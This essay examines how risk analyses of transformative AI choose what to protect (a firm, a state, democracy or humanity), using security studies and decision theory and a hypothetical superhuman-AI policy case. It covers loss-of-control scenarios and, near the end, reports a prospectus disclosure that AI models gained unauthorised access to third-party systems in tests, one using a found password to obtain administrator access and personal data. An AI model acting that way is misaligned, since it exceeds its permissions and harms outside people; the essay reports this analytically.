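# Choosing what to protect in risk analysis of transformative technology

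## What a risk analysis protects and how to state it

Risk analysis is the attempt to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what anyone can do about it. Governments, companies and researchers apply it to transformative technology, meaning technology that could change society as deeply as industrialisation did, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or destroy it, such as nuclear weapons. To judge how bad an outcome would be, the analyst has to decide whose loss counts. The protected unit is the entity whose survival or continuity the analyst treats as central. It may be a firm, a state, a set of democratic institutions, a civilisation or the human species. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a technology will still list different dangers if they protect different units.

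In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of "risk factors", or things that could hurt shareholders' investments, out of 335. They range from the loss of key staff to AI systems that do large-scale harm with no human involved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out a legal fight with the Pentagon, the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an accident so costly that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that all these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The people he finds missing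 include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Chakravorti runs a register of such harms and wants companies to report on them, so he has a stake in the point, but he fairly describes what a prospectus is for.

The second list is for protecting a country, and it is much shorter. In September, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On this view, the main danger is falling behind, and a slowdown is itself a hazard. The day before Trump's reply, Amodei had called for a slowdown to give safety measures time to catch up.

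Some Anthropic researchers were focused on protecting humanity. One resigned that month, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). For someone who shares that concern, the quarrel with the Pentagon and the race with China matter only so far as they change the odds of extinction. Shareholders also list an AI system beyond human control as a risk, but a smaller one, because as shareholders they can lose no more than the value of their shares.

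### Protected unit, loss criterion and securitization

Security scholars call the protected unit the "referent object", which LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* defines as the thing that is threatened and needs protection. The referent object varies by field. It is normally the state in military affairs, but it may be an ecosystem or an endangered species in environmental policy.

Besides naming the unit to protect, the analyst needs a loss criterion, a stated condition under which the unit counts as lost. Suppose a country keeps its flag, its borders and its seat at the United Nations, but its government takes instructions from a foreign government. The country has survived if the criterion is the end of legal statehood, but it has been lost if the criterion is the end of independent decision-making. Similarly, if a pandemic kills all but ten thousand people, humanity has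 not been lost under the criterion of extinction, the death of every member of the species. An analyst who finds that answer absurd has the wrong criterion for what he or she cares about.

People also name protected units in order to get things done. In the 1990s the international-relations scholar Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, argued that the word "security" works like a promise or a bet: whoever utters it performs an act. An official who calls some development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Securitization is the successful performance of this act. The standard definition comes from Wæver's later book with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, and E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes it: a speaker stages an issue as an existential threat to a referent object and so wins support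 for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". An audience has to agree. If it refuses, an account of the theory on E-International Relations explains, there has been a "securitising move" and nothing more. (Where the unit is larger than a state, scholars speak of macrosecuritization.)

Securitization concerns what people accept as a threat, whether or not it is actually dangerous. An analyst who writes that AI threatens the survival of the nation, or of humanity, is estimating a risk and may also be giving someone an argument for suspending ordinary rules.

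Wæver himself doubted that the concept of security should extend beyond the state. Once scholars apply it to individuals or to the world, he argued, they have no place to stop, and "security" becomes another word for everything politically desirable. His example is a scheme by Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who based security on the four human needs of survival, development, freedom and identity, so that almost anything could count as a security problem. This is a good objection to vague units, but it has less force against large ones, because a large unit can still be precisely defined. "The death of all human beings" is a far narrower criterion than "damage to the national interest", although the species is larger than any nation.

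### Security as a low probability of damage

Wæver studied security as a political practice, but an older line of work is more useful for comparing policies. It begins with *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* by the political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), written when American politicians of every kind had begun to justify their proposals by appealing to national security. Wolfers noticed that in the debates over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping project with economic aims, defenders spoke mainly of its value for military defence, while some opponents stressed how easily an enemy could attack it. Because both sides could appeal to national security, the term gave little guidance, and people could use it to make whatever they already favoured sound attractive.

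Wolfers defined security in two senses. Objectively, it measures "the absence of threats to acquired values"; subjectively, the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. The two can differ. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees because it considered its position exceptionally dangerous, while other members of the League of Nations suspected it of hysteria. In both senses, security is a matter of degree, like wealth or power.

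"Values" here means anything an actor has and wants to keep, including territory, independence, lives, income and liberties. Wolfers thought survival had seldom been at stake for the major powers, and that most of what they called security policy protected other things, such as rank, possessions and special privileges.

David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, kept this idea but changed the wording to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". His reason was the earthquake. A state that fears attack builds up a deterrent, and the deterrent makes the attack less likely. A state that fears earthquakes adopts building codes, which do nothing to the earthquake and a great deal for the people indoors. Under the older wording the threat is as present as before; under the new one security has clearly improved. For a single kind of event the point can go into symbols:

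P(damage) = P(event) × P(damage | event)

The last term is the probability of damage if the event happens. Deterrence lowers the first factor and building codes lower the second.

The change matters for AI because many of its dangers involve no attacker. A model that a company trained carelessly may do great harm that nobody intended. A rule against building such models lowers the first factor, and a power grid that engineers can still run by hand lowers the second. Baldwin's wording covers both, as well as the hostile uses that Wolfers had in mind.

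The word "acquired" also limits security in this sense to what people already have, so it excludes the cures and wealth they hope to get from AI. A policy decision should still count these as benefits that a cautious policy may forgo. The restriction is a bigger problem for analysts who want to protect humanity's long-term future, most of which nobody has acquired yet. They must say explicitly that future goods count.

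### Baldwin's seven questions

Baldwin's definition leaves two questions open, whose values and which values, and he added five more for anyone who has to choose a policy. He wrote mainly about states but held that most of the scheme applies at any level from the individual to humanity. To illustrate each question, suppose an energy ministry is studying the danger that somebody will use AI to break into the computers that run the country's power grid.

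Baldwin requires an analyst to answer the question "security for whom?", but he accepts almost any answer because the right one depends on what the analyst wants to find out. The ministry could protect the power companies, the households or the state. The choice matters because a blackout whose cost a company may recover from its insurer may also kill a patient on a ventilator at home.

*For which values?* The ministry might list lives, continuous supply, customers' private data and independence from foreign suppliers. It can add peace of mind, which is how Baldwin makes room for Wolfers's subjective sense. He advises against writing "vital interests" or "core values" here, because those phrases settle in advance how much security matters beside other goals. (He distinguishes three ways of valuing it, which bear on whether a unit matters in itself.)

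Complete security is out of reach, so a ministry protecting a power grid has to decide how much security it wants. It might pick a level of one major blackout from an attack in fifty years, then ask what it would take to get to one in a hundred years. Baldwin regards this as an ordinary economic problem of dividing scarce resources among competing ends. He cites an American general, Jacob Devers, who held that a half-secure nation is not secure at all, but by that standard no grid would be secure.

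*From what threats?* During the Cold War, he complains, people spoke of "the Communist threat" without saying whether they meant ideas, trade or armies. "The AI threat" is ambiguous in the same way. The ministry may be worried about criminals who rent a model, a foreign military, or one of the grid's own AI agents that goes beyond its instructions. A defence against one of these may be useless against another.

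Baldwin also asks by what means to pursue security. Engineers can patch the software or keep manual controls in working order. The government can restrict access to the most capable models, threaten retaliation or seek an agreement with a neighbour. Baldwin raised this question because many scholars of his day defined security studies as the study of military force, which favoured military answers from the start.

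*At what cost?* Cost means the other goals that the ministry gives up. For instance, restricting access to capable models also keeps them from engineers who would use them to find flaws before attackers do. Analysts rarely claim that costs are irrelevant, but they can give that impression by leaving them out. Baldwin found this omission among both critics and defenders of military spending.

*In what time period?* Baldwin gives the example of a household with difficult neighbours. A high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may work in the short run, but making friends with the neighbours may work better in the long run. The ministry could disconnect vulnerable equipment this winter or replace the control software over ten years. Money and staff used for one are not available for the other.

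Some discussions don't need all seven answers in detail. Baldwin says scholarly communication needs at least some indication of how much security is sought, for which values of which actors, and against which threats. Comparing policies also requires specifying the means, the costs and the time period. He also warns against answering too broadly. If national security covers threats to everything a state values, it means roughly the same as national welfare and no longer distinguishes one goal from another.

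If the ministry skips the first two questions, its report might conclude that AI-assisted attacks pose a small risk to the grid. Even if every number in the report is correct, that could be true for the companies, which are insured, and false for the patients, whom the report doesn't mention. The conclusion depends on the assumption that only the companies' losses count. Because the report never states this assumption, a reader who would reject it can't see it to challenge it.

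Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins has the same gap. He did not specify whether the winner is the government, the American AI companies or the population, or what any of them would keep by winning. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, states more specifically that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" of such AI will set global standards and collect "the economic and security rewards". A person who cares most about those rewards and a person who cares most about human survival could agree on every forecast and still disagree about a slowdown. Here they probably disagree about the forecasts too, since Superville and Tang report that Trump also said the critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. One way to separate the two disagreements is to ask each side whether it would change its policy if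 it accepted the other's probabilities. If it would not, the dispute is at least partly about what to protect or how to weigh it.

Baldwin observes that scholars who replace "national security" with "global security" have said whose security they mean but left the other questions unanswered. The theorist Kenneth Waltz held that states seek survival before anything else, and Baldwin asks in response, "Survival of which values?" The same question applies to a sentence such as "AI threatens humanity", which may refer to people's lives, their freedom or what their descendants could achieve. A policy that protects one of these can damage another.

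### The running case

We can test each choice of unit on a hypothetical decision. A democratic government must choose between two policies on superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. The first is a fast national programme, in which the government pools money, computing power and researchers to build such AI before any rival does. The second is a verified international limit. The country and its rivals would agree not to build AI above a certain level of capability, and inspectors could check that everyone complied.

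Both options have real-world parallels, though those for the second are loose. The American website just mentioned announces a race for "super intelligence" that the country intends to win, and in October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but this was only an agreement to talk (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Two months later the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The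 inspectors in the running case are therefore a generous assumption.

The government considers three scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A rival state gains superhuman AI first and forces the country to obey it. | The population and the legal state, without independence |
| Seizure | A small domestic group uses superhuman AI to take power and keep it. | The population and an independent state, without democracy |
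| Loss of control | Nobody can correct or stop a superhuman AI system, and everyone dies. | No people, and so no state or institutions |

Anthropic's lawyers and executives considered these kinds of dangers real enough to warn investors about them. Nolan quotes their warnings that AI could concentrate power "both within and between countries" and that autonomous systems could cause harm at scale "without human intervention".

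The two policies affect the scenarios differently. A fast programme may make coercion less likely, since the country has a better chance of arriving first. It also puts an extremely powerful tool into a few hands at home and leaves less time for safety work, so it may make seizure and loss of control more likely. A limit that holds reduces all three dangers, but if a rival cheats and the inspectors miss it, the country faces coercion without a comparable tool of its own. The size of these effects is an empirical matter, and the case supplies no probabilities at this stage, but the choice of unit makes a difference even without them. An analyst who protects the independence of the state counts coercion as a total loss but may not count seizure as a loss, because the state remains independent under its new rulers. An analyst who protects the species, with extinction as the loss criterion, counts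 neither as a loss.

Advocates on both sides can securitize the decision. Supporters of the programme can argue that nothing else will matter if the country loses the race, and ask parliament to waive oversight. Supporters of the limit can argue that nothing else will matter if everyone is dead, and ask parliament to let foreign inspectors into private data centres. Both requests have costs, which the analysis should list under Baldwin's sixth question, "at what cost?", even in an emergency.

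### The order of work

Wolfers wanted decision-makers to choose first the values that deserve protection, then the level of security, then the means. He admitted that people seldom reason so neatly and tend to judge a course of action as a whole, ends and means together. An order is still useful for checking an analysis, one's own or somebody else's, because each step depends on the ones before it. For the choice of a protected unit the steps are these:

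1. Name the unit. "Society" or "our security" will not do, since readers will fill in different things.
2. Test its value. A unit may have final value, which is value for its own sake, or only instrumental value, because it protects or produces something else. Wolfers ranked national independence high partly because it can guarantee liberty, justice and peace. Where it fails to do that, part of the case for protecting it goes.
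3. Define its loss, precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a described outcome meets the criterion. In the running case they should be able to say whether coercion counts.
4. Trace the risks and policies that follow. This is where Baldwin's questions about threats, means, costs and period come in, along with the estimates of probability.
5. Compare units. Repeat the analysis with at least one other unit and see whether the preferred policy changes. If it does, the government has to defend its choice of unit as openly as it defends its forecasts.

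## Deciding whether a unit matters in itself

Governments protect banks, ports and regiments, and hardly anyone thinks these things matter for their own sake. A bank matters because people keep their savings in it. It is harder to say whether a state or a species is like a bank in this respect, and the answer affects how an analyst should count its loss.

Decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices, has a simple procedure for finding out whether a unit matters in itself. Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter to the decision-maker in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve a fundamental one. Keeney recommends asking "Why do I care about this value?" about every item on the list, and repeating the question until the answer is no longer another means. In his example, an oil pipeline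 company wants its workers to follow safety procedures because that makes for sound construction, and it wants sound construction because that prevents accidents. It wants to prevent accidents partly because they kill people, and it has no further reason to give for why those deaths matter.

Suppose a minister in the running case wants to protect the country's lead in AI. Asked why, she says that a rival with a lead could force the country to obey it. Asked why that would be bad, she says that a country ought to govern itself. One colleague would stop there because he values self-government regardless of its consequences. Another would add that self-government protects citizens' liberties and lives, and stop there. The questions show that none of the three values the lead for its own sake. The officials still disagree about whether self-government matters in itself, and asking "why?" again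 won't settle that, since the procedure only brings out what people already value.

Keeney also warns that people typically list only half of the values relevant to a decision, and that the ones they miss matter to them as much as the ones they list. Members of a group also anchor on what others have said, so he asks each person separately. A committee of defence officials that draws up its list together will probably produce a short one with the state at the top.

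His scheme needs one adjustment for choosing a protected unit. He counts costs and revenue among the fundamental objectives for a pipeline, which is sensible for engineers, who don't need to ask what the shareholders want the money for. But nobody wants revenue for its own sake, so an objective can be fundamental to one decision without having final value. An analyst choosing what to protect has to keep asking why each objective matters until they reach something valued for its own sake.

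### The replacement test

Another way to check whether a unit matters in itself is to imagine something else doing all of its work equally well, and ask whether anything would be lost. If a new company took over the power grid with the same staff, prices and reliability, most customers wouldn't notice, which suggests that the old company had only instrumental value. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the contrasting example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A ballpoint writes better, but a museum that swapped the pen for one would lose something. Lincoln's pen has final value because of its history, regardless of how well it writes.

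The test can mislead when the imagined replacement does less than the original. Someone may feel that a local newspaper is irreplaceable because the substitute they imagine doesn't send a reporter to council meetings, and the feeling may go away if the substitute does that too. A thing can also have final value even if it has an adequate substitute. On some views, happiness has final value even though one person's happiness can make up for the absence of another's. The test shows whether a particular thing matters beyond what it does, so the analyst has to specify what would count as the same thing again.

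### Individuals

Many people who ask whether a state or nation matters in itself conclude that only individual human beings do. Philosophers call the general position value individualism. It holds that only the lives of individuals have final value, and that a group is valuable only for what it adds to those lives. One argument for it is that a group has no experiences. The end of a state may be a disaster for millions of people, but the state itself feels no pain that could be added to theirs. Supporters can also point to the harm governments have done to people in the name of nations.

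The best-known application to security is the *Human Development Report* of 1994, in which the United Nations Development Programme complained that security had for too long meant the security of territory and states. It proposed "human security", with people as the protected unit, and listed seven kinds: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. Changing the unit changed the ranking of dangers. By the programme's figures, people in developing countries were 33 times as likely to die of malnutrition or preventable disease as in a war of external aggression, yet those countries had about twenty soldiers for every doctor.

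Barry Buzan, one of the founders of securitization theory, called human security a reductionist idea. Following Thomas Hobbes, he argued that individuals without a state cannot protect themselves from one another, and that any state able to protect them can also endanger them. He concluded that the security of states can't be reduced to that of persons. But these are facts about how people get protection, and a value individualist can accept them all and conclude that the state is an indispensable and dangerous means of protecting people. Baldwin makes a similar point against Buzan, arguing that a state's pursuit of security may well clash with an individual's, but that this is an empirical fact rather than a contradiction in the concept of security.

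In the running case, an individualist has to estimate more than an analyst who protects the state. Coercion and seizure are bad to the extent that people die, lose liberties or live worse, and the phrase "loss of independence" doesn't specify how much of this would happen. Loss of control is worse than either because everyone dies, but individualism may not capture everything bad about it. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen notes that billions of people are going to die anyway, many of them horribly and too early, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. An individualist can count the years of life that everybody loses, but can't count the absence of successors as a further loss unless people who might have lived count too.

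### Political communities

The political theorist Michael Walzer holds that communities have a claim to protection that goes beyond the safety of their members. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), a reply to critics, he separates the state from the community it serves. Citizens defend one another and their common life, and the government is only their instrument for doing so. Outsiders have to respect that common life, meaning the history, religion and politics that a people has made together.

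In the reply, Walzer tests the idea with an imagined case. Algerian revolutionaries have promised a secular democracy but produced a repressive religious and military regime, though one with deep roots in the country's culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn everybody there into a Swedish-style social democrat, able to run a free state and without any sense of loss. Walzer thinks Sweden should not use it, because the old religion and politics are values for the Algerians, and the Swedes' own values can't override them. This is close to a pure replacement test, because the new regime would govern better and nobody would miss the old one, yet something about the replacement still seems wrong.

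It is less clear why using the chemical would be wrong. An individualist can say that it wrongs each Algerian by altering his or her mind without consent, and need not mention the community. To remove that complication, suppose instead that the Algerians' grandchildren gradually adopt Swedish habits through films and emigration. Some people would regret the loss of a way of life, as they regret the death of a language whose last speakers have all learned another. Others would see nothing to regret if the grandchildren were content. Only someone who feels the regret is treating the community as valuable in itself. Walzer may not be treating it that way, since he derives the rights of political communities from the rights of the people in them.

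David Luban objects in *The Romance of the Nation State* that the unified nation-state is a myth, a "romance" that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. He puts the basic human rights to security and subsistence first, and holds that outsiders may breach a state's sovereignty to protect them. The objection is strong when a regime imposes its culture by force, as in Walzer's Algeria, where women are subordinate under a tradition they had little part in shaping. It is weaker against a community that its members would endorse if asked.

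An analyst can partly settle this dispute by finding out which members would miss the common life and which would welcome its end, but some disagreement will remain. In the coercion scenario, the rival might govern competently, cut taxes and leave people's private lives alone. The loss would then be fairly small by Luban's standard, as long as basic rights were safe, but grave from the first day by Walzer's, because the people would no longer shape their own politics.

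### Humanity and its successors

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, all else equal, which leads to the expected-value arguments about the long-term future. The other is that humanity has final value, and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value.

If the aim is more happy lives, trillions of people living at once, followed by extinction, are as good as the same number spread over a long history. The appeal to final value avoids this awkward result. Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that is not also a reason to enlarge it, and he points out that people who cherish or protect a thing need not want more things of the same kind.

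Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, replies that there cannot be more than one humanity, only more humans. If the value lies in humans, then respecting it does not require anyone to create more of them, and people may let the species die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She contrasts the Great Sphinx of Giza, which an admirer can preserve without building another, with a forest, which lasts only if people plant new trees as the old ones die. The forest seems to me less of a problem for Frick than she suggests. A forester who values the forest has a reason to plant enough trees to keep it going but no reason to plant as many as possible, which is what Frick wanted to say about people. She also asks how many people are enough, and that difficulty remains.

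Finneron-Burns reports that Frick finds humanity special for its capacities, including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make art and science, and that he wants it to survive "in a flourishing state". For the replacement test, she imagines that no humans are left, but that people have copied their minds into computers or AI has become conscious, and the machines reason, create and enjoy themselves at least as much as people ever did. This case is awkward for Frick because the machines have some of the capacities he values. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers who study threats to humanity, need not regard it as a loss. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, and Ord would extend the word to new kinds of moral agents. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives,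 people ought to engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Finneron-Burns resists this and includes human bodies in her definition of humanity. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she argues that who has these capacities makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may matter to human beings that their own kind has them. People value their own children's drawings in much the same way, and nobody thinks they are irrational for doing so. But a nationalist can defend favoring the nation on the same grounds. Anyone who puts humanity ahead of equally capable machines out of kinship, but refuses to put the nation ahead of equally deserving foreigners, needs to explain how the two cases differ.

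In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler starts from people alive today. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but all humans have become infertile. He thinks most people would lose heart in much of what they do. Cancer research would seem pointless, and perhaps writing a novel would too, even though nobody's life would be shorter. In his view, the worth of these activities depends on people living after us, most of them strangers.

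So far, successors matter because good lives now depend on them, which an individualist can accept. Scheffler thinks people also care about humanity's survival in its own right, since otherwise the prospect of its end would hardly dismay them so much. But a distant end dismays people less. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because an end billions of years away does not make homework pointless. The argument therefore supports protecting the next few generations more strongly than protecting the next million years. It also applies awkwardly to a technology that kills everyone without warning, because people's projects would fail but nobody would live through the loss of purpose that Scheffler describes.

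### Democracy as a contested case

People can defend democratic institutions equally firmly for different kinds of reasons. Some value them for their results. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, and the philosopher Richard Arneson holds that democracy is valuable only for its results. Others value democracy in itself. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that an equal vote publicly treats people as equals when they disagree about how to live together, and that denying some people a say ranks their judgement and interests below other people's.

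The replacement here would be a council, or an AI system, that made laws as good as parliament's and respected every liberty except the vote. Arneson's view implies that nothing would be lost if the arrangement really was as good and stayed that way. That is a lot to assume, because rulers whom nobody can remove have little reason to stay considerate. On Christiano's view, citizens would lose their standing as equals even if the laws were excellent.

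In the seizure scenario, an analyst who agrees with Arneson has to forecast how the small group will govern, while one who agrees with Christiano can count the seizure as a loss without that forecast. Neither has to believe that parliaments matter apart from people, since equal standing belongs to individuals.

### How much security a valuable unit deserves

Even a unit that matters in itself has to compete with other things for money and attention. Baldwin describes three ways to decide how much security matters relative to other goals, and rejects two of them.

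On the *prime-value approach*, security comes before everything, because without it people can enjoy nothing else. Hobbes famously argued that life without security would be nasty, brutish and short. Baldwin replies that life without breathable air, drinkable water, salt or food would be short too, so the same argument would put each of them first. People also don't behave as if security came first. Prehistoric people left the safety of their caves to look for food, settlers choose not to live on high mountain-tops, and states at war go on feeding and housing their populations. Absolute security is unattainable, so a government that put security first could never justify spending on anything else.

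The *core-value approach* treats security as one of several important values, but someone still has to justify the choice of core values. If these always outrank the rest, no resources are left for other values. Baldwin objects to defining security threats as urgent or drastic ones for the same reason he objects to the phrase "vital interests". The objection also applies to an analyst who treats the word "existential" as proof of priority.

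Baldwin prefers the *marginal-value approach*, which considers the value of the next increment of security rather than of security as a whole. A glass of water is worth a great deal to someone in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. Likewise, a bit more security is worth more to a country that has hardly any than to one that has plenty. He bases this on diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each further unit of a good to be worth less than the one before. A government should spend on security only as long as the next dollar does more good there than it would elsewhere. It can use this rule to work out how many frigates to build, which it cannot do from Hobbes or a list of core values.

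The approach also separates whether something matters in itself from how much priority it should get, which people often confuse when they argue about what to protect. Breathable air has only instrumental value, yet a suffocating person would give anything for it. No sensible government would go to war over Lincoln's pen, even though it has final value. Showing that the nation or humanity matters in itself therefore doesn't show that it should come first.

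### Irreversible losses

Marginal reasoning is hardest to apply where a loss is total and permanent. Nobody can buy slightly less extinction. People can buy a lower probability of it, however, and Keeney gives an example of the kind of question this involves: is it worth $30 million to reduce the chance that an offshore platform will fail from 2 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 1,000? If the decision-maker goes by expected losses, then for a loss of size L, a cut in its probability from p₀ to p₁ is worth

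(p₀ − p₁) × L

If the $30 million buys one year's reduction, it is worth paying when L is more than $30 billion.

The formula shows a weakness in Baldwin's argument. Every percentage point is worth the same, whether the risk falls from 10% to 9% or from 1% to zero. Unlike water, then, security against one fixed loss does not become less valuable as a country gets more of it. The return on spending still diminishes, because people take the cheapest precautions first. Suppose the first billion dollars lowers the risk of some catastrophe from 10% to 6%, the second lowers it to 4% and the third to 3%. If a point is worth $400 million, the first billion buys $1.6 billion of safety and the second only $800 million, so the government should stop after one. If a point is worth $10 billion, it should spend all three and look for further precautions. Baldwin's rule still holds, but for a large enough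 loss it leads to nearly the same decision as the prime-value approach.

Much then depends on L. The owner of a platform can estimate L by adding up repairs, lost production and compensation. Extinction leaves nobody to compensate, and an analyst's figure for L will mostly reflect a view about whether future people count. Setting L to infinity does not help, because any policy that leaves some risk then has an infinite expected loss. A 1% risk and a 50% risk come out equally bad, and the government is back to putting everything into security.

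A company that loses a platform can build another and take more care, but a unit that nobody can restore has to survive every year. An official who dismisses each year's risk as negligible will miss how small risks add up over time. At an annual risk of 2 in 1,000, the chance of losing the unit within a century is about 18%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is about 10%.

Governments also tend to find the right level of spending by trial and error, which they can't do after a permanent loss. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more later, the chance to act on what they learn has value now, and an analyst should count the loss of that chance against any irreversible choice.

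Their result is relevant to units whose final value is in doubt. A government that regrets abolishing a statistical office can found another, but if it lets a people's way of life disappear and later decides that the value individualists were wrong, it cannot bring that way of life back. Doubt about final value is therefore a reason for extra caution about permanent losses. It does not decide between the two policies in the running case, because both risk such losses. A fast programme might produce a system that nobody can stop, while a limit might let a rival that cheats gain permanent power over the country.

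### Obsolete means and double counting

People sometimes go on protecting a means after it has stopped serving its end. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a mild version in which people who develop air-pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of pollutants, although stakeholders also care about health, visibility and jobs. In the running case, inspectors might enforce the international limit by capping the computing power used to train a model. Computing power matters here only as a guide to capability. If developers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it, the inspectors can report full compliance while the danger grows. A state can also become an obsolete means. If a government suspends elections and closes newspapers to preserve the country's independence, that independence may no longer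 protect elections or a free press.

One sign of this error is that the analysis has indicators for the unit but none for what the unit is for. Another is that the unit's defenders can't say what would make them give it up, which they should be able to do if they value it as a means. If they value it for its own sake, they may reasonably say that nothing would, but then they should argue for that directly instead of relying on the unit's good results.

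Double counting is harder to spot. Keeney warns that evaluating policies against both means objectives and fundamental objectives counts the same value twice. In *A value model for evaluating homeland security decisions*, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2017) give examples of objectives that essentially everyone accepts: fewer deaths from terrorism, less damage to infrastructure, less inconvenience to the public, the protection of civil liberties and lower costs. If a ruined bridge matters because people die on it, commuters have to take a longer route and somebody has to pay for a new one, the objectives for deaths, inconvenience and costs may already cover all the harm counted as damage to infrastructure.

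An analyst can also count the same harm twice by scoring both a unit and its members. Suppose a disaster kills 100,000 people and breaks up their country. The analyst enters 100,000 deaths under "citizens" and then a very large loss under "the nation", but that second loss is large because 100,000 people died. A quick check is to split the country into ten provinces and score each of them as well. If the total rises even though the disaster has hurt nobody else, the analyst is counting the members more than once.

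The replacement test supplies the remedy. Hold the fate of every member fixed, take away the unit, and ask how much worse that is. Only this remainder belongs in the sum beside the members' own losses:

total loss = losses to members + what the loss of the unit adds

For a value individualist, the last term is zero. Someone who follows Walzer has to count the end of a common life either as a loss to the members or as a further loss, but not both. Someone who follows Frick would count the deaths of everyone alive once, then add whatever is lost because humanity has ended.

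Keeping the terms apart also matters because, as Finneron-Burns observes, if humanity is something separate from individual humans, its good can conflict with theirs. For example, deep cuts in consumption to avert a climate catastrophe might prolong humanity's existence but make present people worse off, perhaps to the point of real suffering. She is unsure whether the value of humanity could outweigh that harm. An analyst who gives "humanity" a single score has already assumed an answer, probably without noticing.

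## Taking the firm as the unit

Enterprise risk management, the standard way companies analyse risk, takes the company as the protected unit. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. The board sets them, for instance a level of revenue or the launch of a product. Managers then list possible events in a register, score each by its likelihood and its effect on the objectives, and choose whether to avoid it, reduce it, insure against it or accept it.

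Such a register doesn't need a column for harm to outsiders. If an AI developer's model gives a stranger bad medical advice and she dies, her death enters the register through what it may cost the company: her family may sue, a regulator may impose a fine or a new rule, and hospitals that read about the case may cancel their contracts. If nobody connects her death to the model, it costs the company nothing. A board can make the death count directly by adopting "our products kill nobody" as an objective, but the method doesn't require this.

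For one kind of accident, the expected cost to the firm is roughly

p × min(s × H, A)

Here p is the probability of the accident, H is the harm to everyone, s is the share of that harm that comes back to the firm, and A is everything the firm has to lose. The firm's cost is the smaller of the two terms in brackets. Scattered harms add almost nothing to this cost because s is close to zero, as when someone wrongly flagged by an algorithm never learns which company to sue. The cost of an enormous harm is capped at A because a company can't lose more than it has.

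Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $200 million to cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society but at most $50 million to the developer, because it can't lose more than it owns. A developer that protects only itself will therefore not pay for the precaution. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

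### What developers tell investors

Anthropic's prospectus presents several harms to outsiders as costs to the firm. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the prospectus discloses that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. That person lost some privacy at once, but shareholders lose money only if the incident leads to lawsuits, stricter rules or fewer customers.

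A precaution that protects the public can also appear as a hazard to the firm. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An analyst protecting citizens from surveillance would count that refusal as a safeguard. Nolan reports that the prospectus lists the resulting dispute as a risk, because it could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. The prospectus also treats the company's candour as a risk, and Chakravorti quotes its warning that public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

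Harms that don't obviously hurt the company get less space. Chakravorti found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on it too much. His register includes a Polish doctor whose skills eroded this way. Her patients may be worse off, but it is hard to see how they would sue a software company for that.

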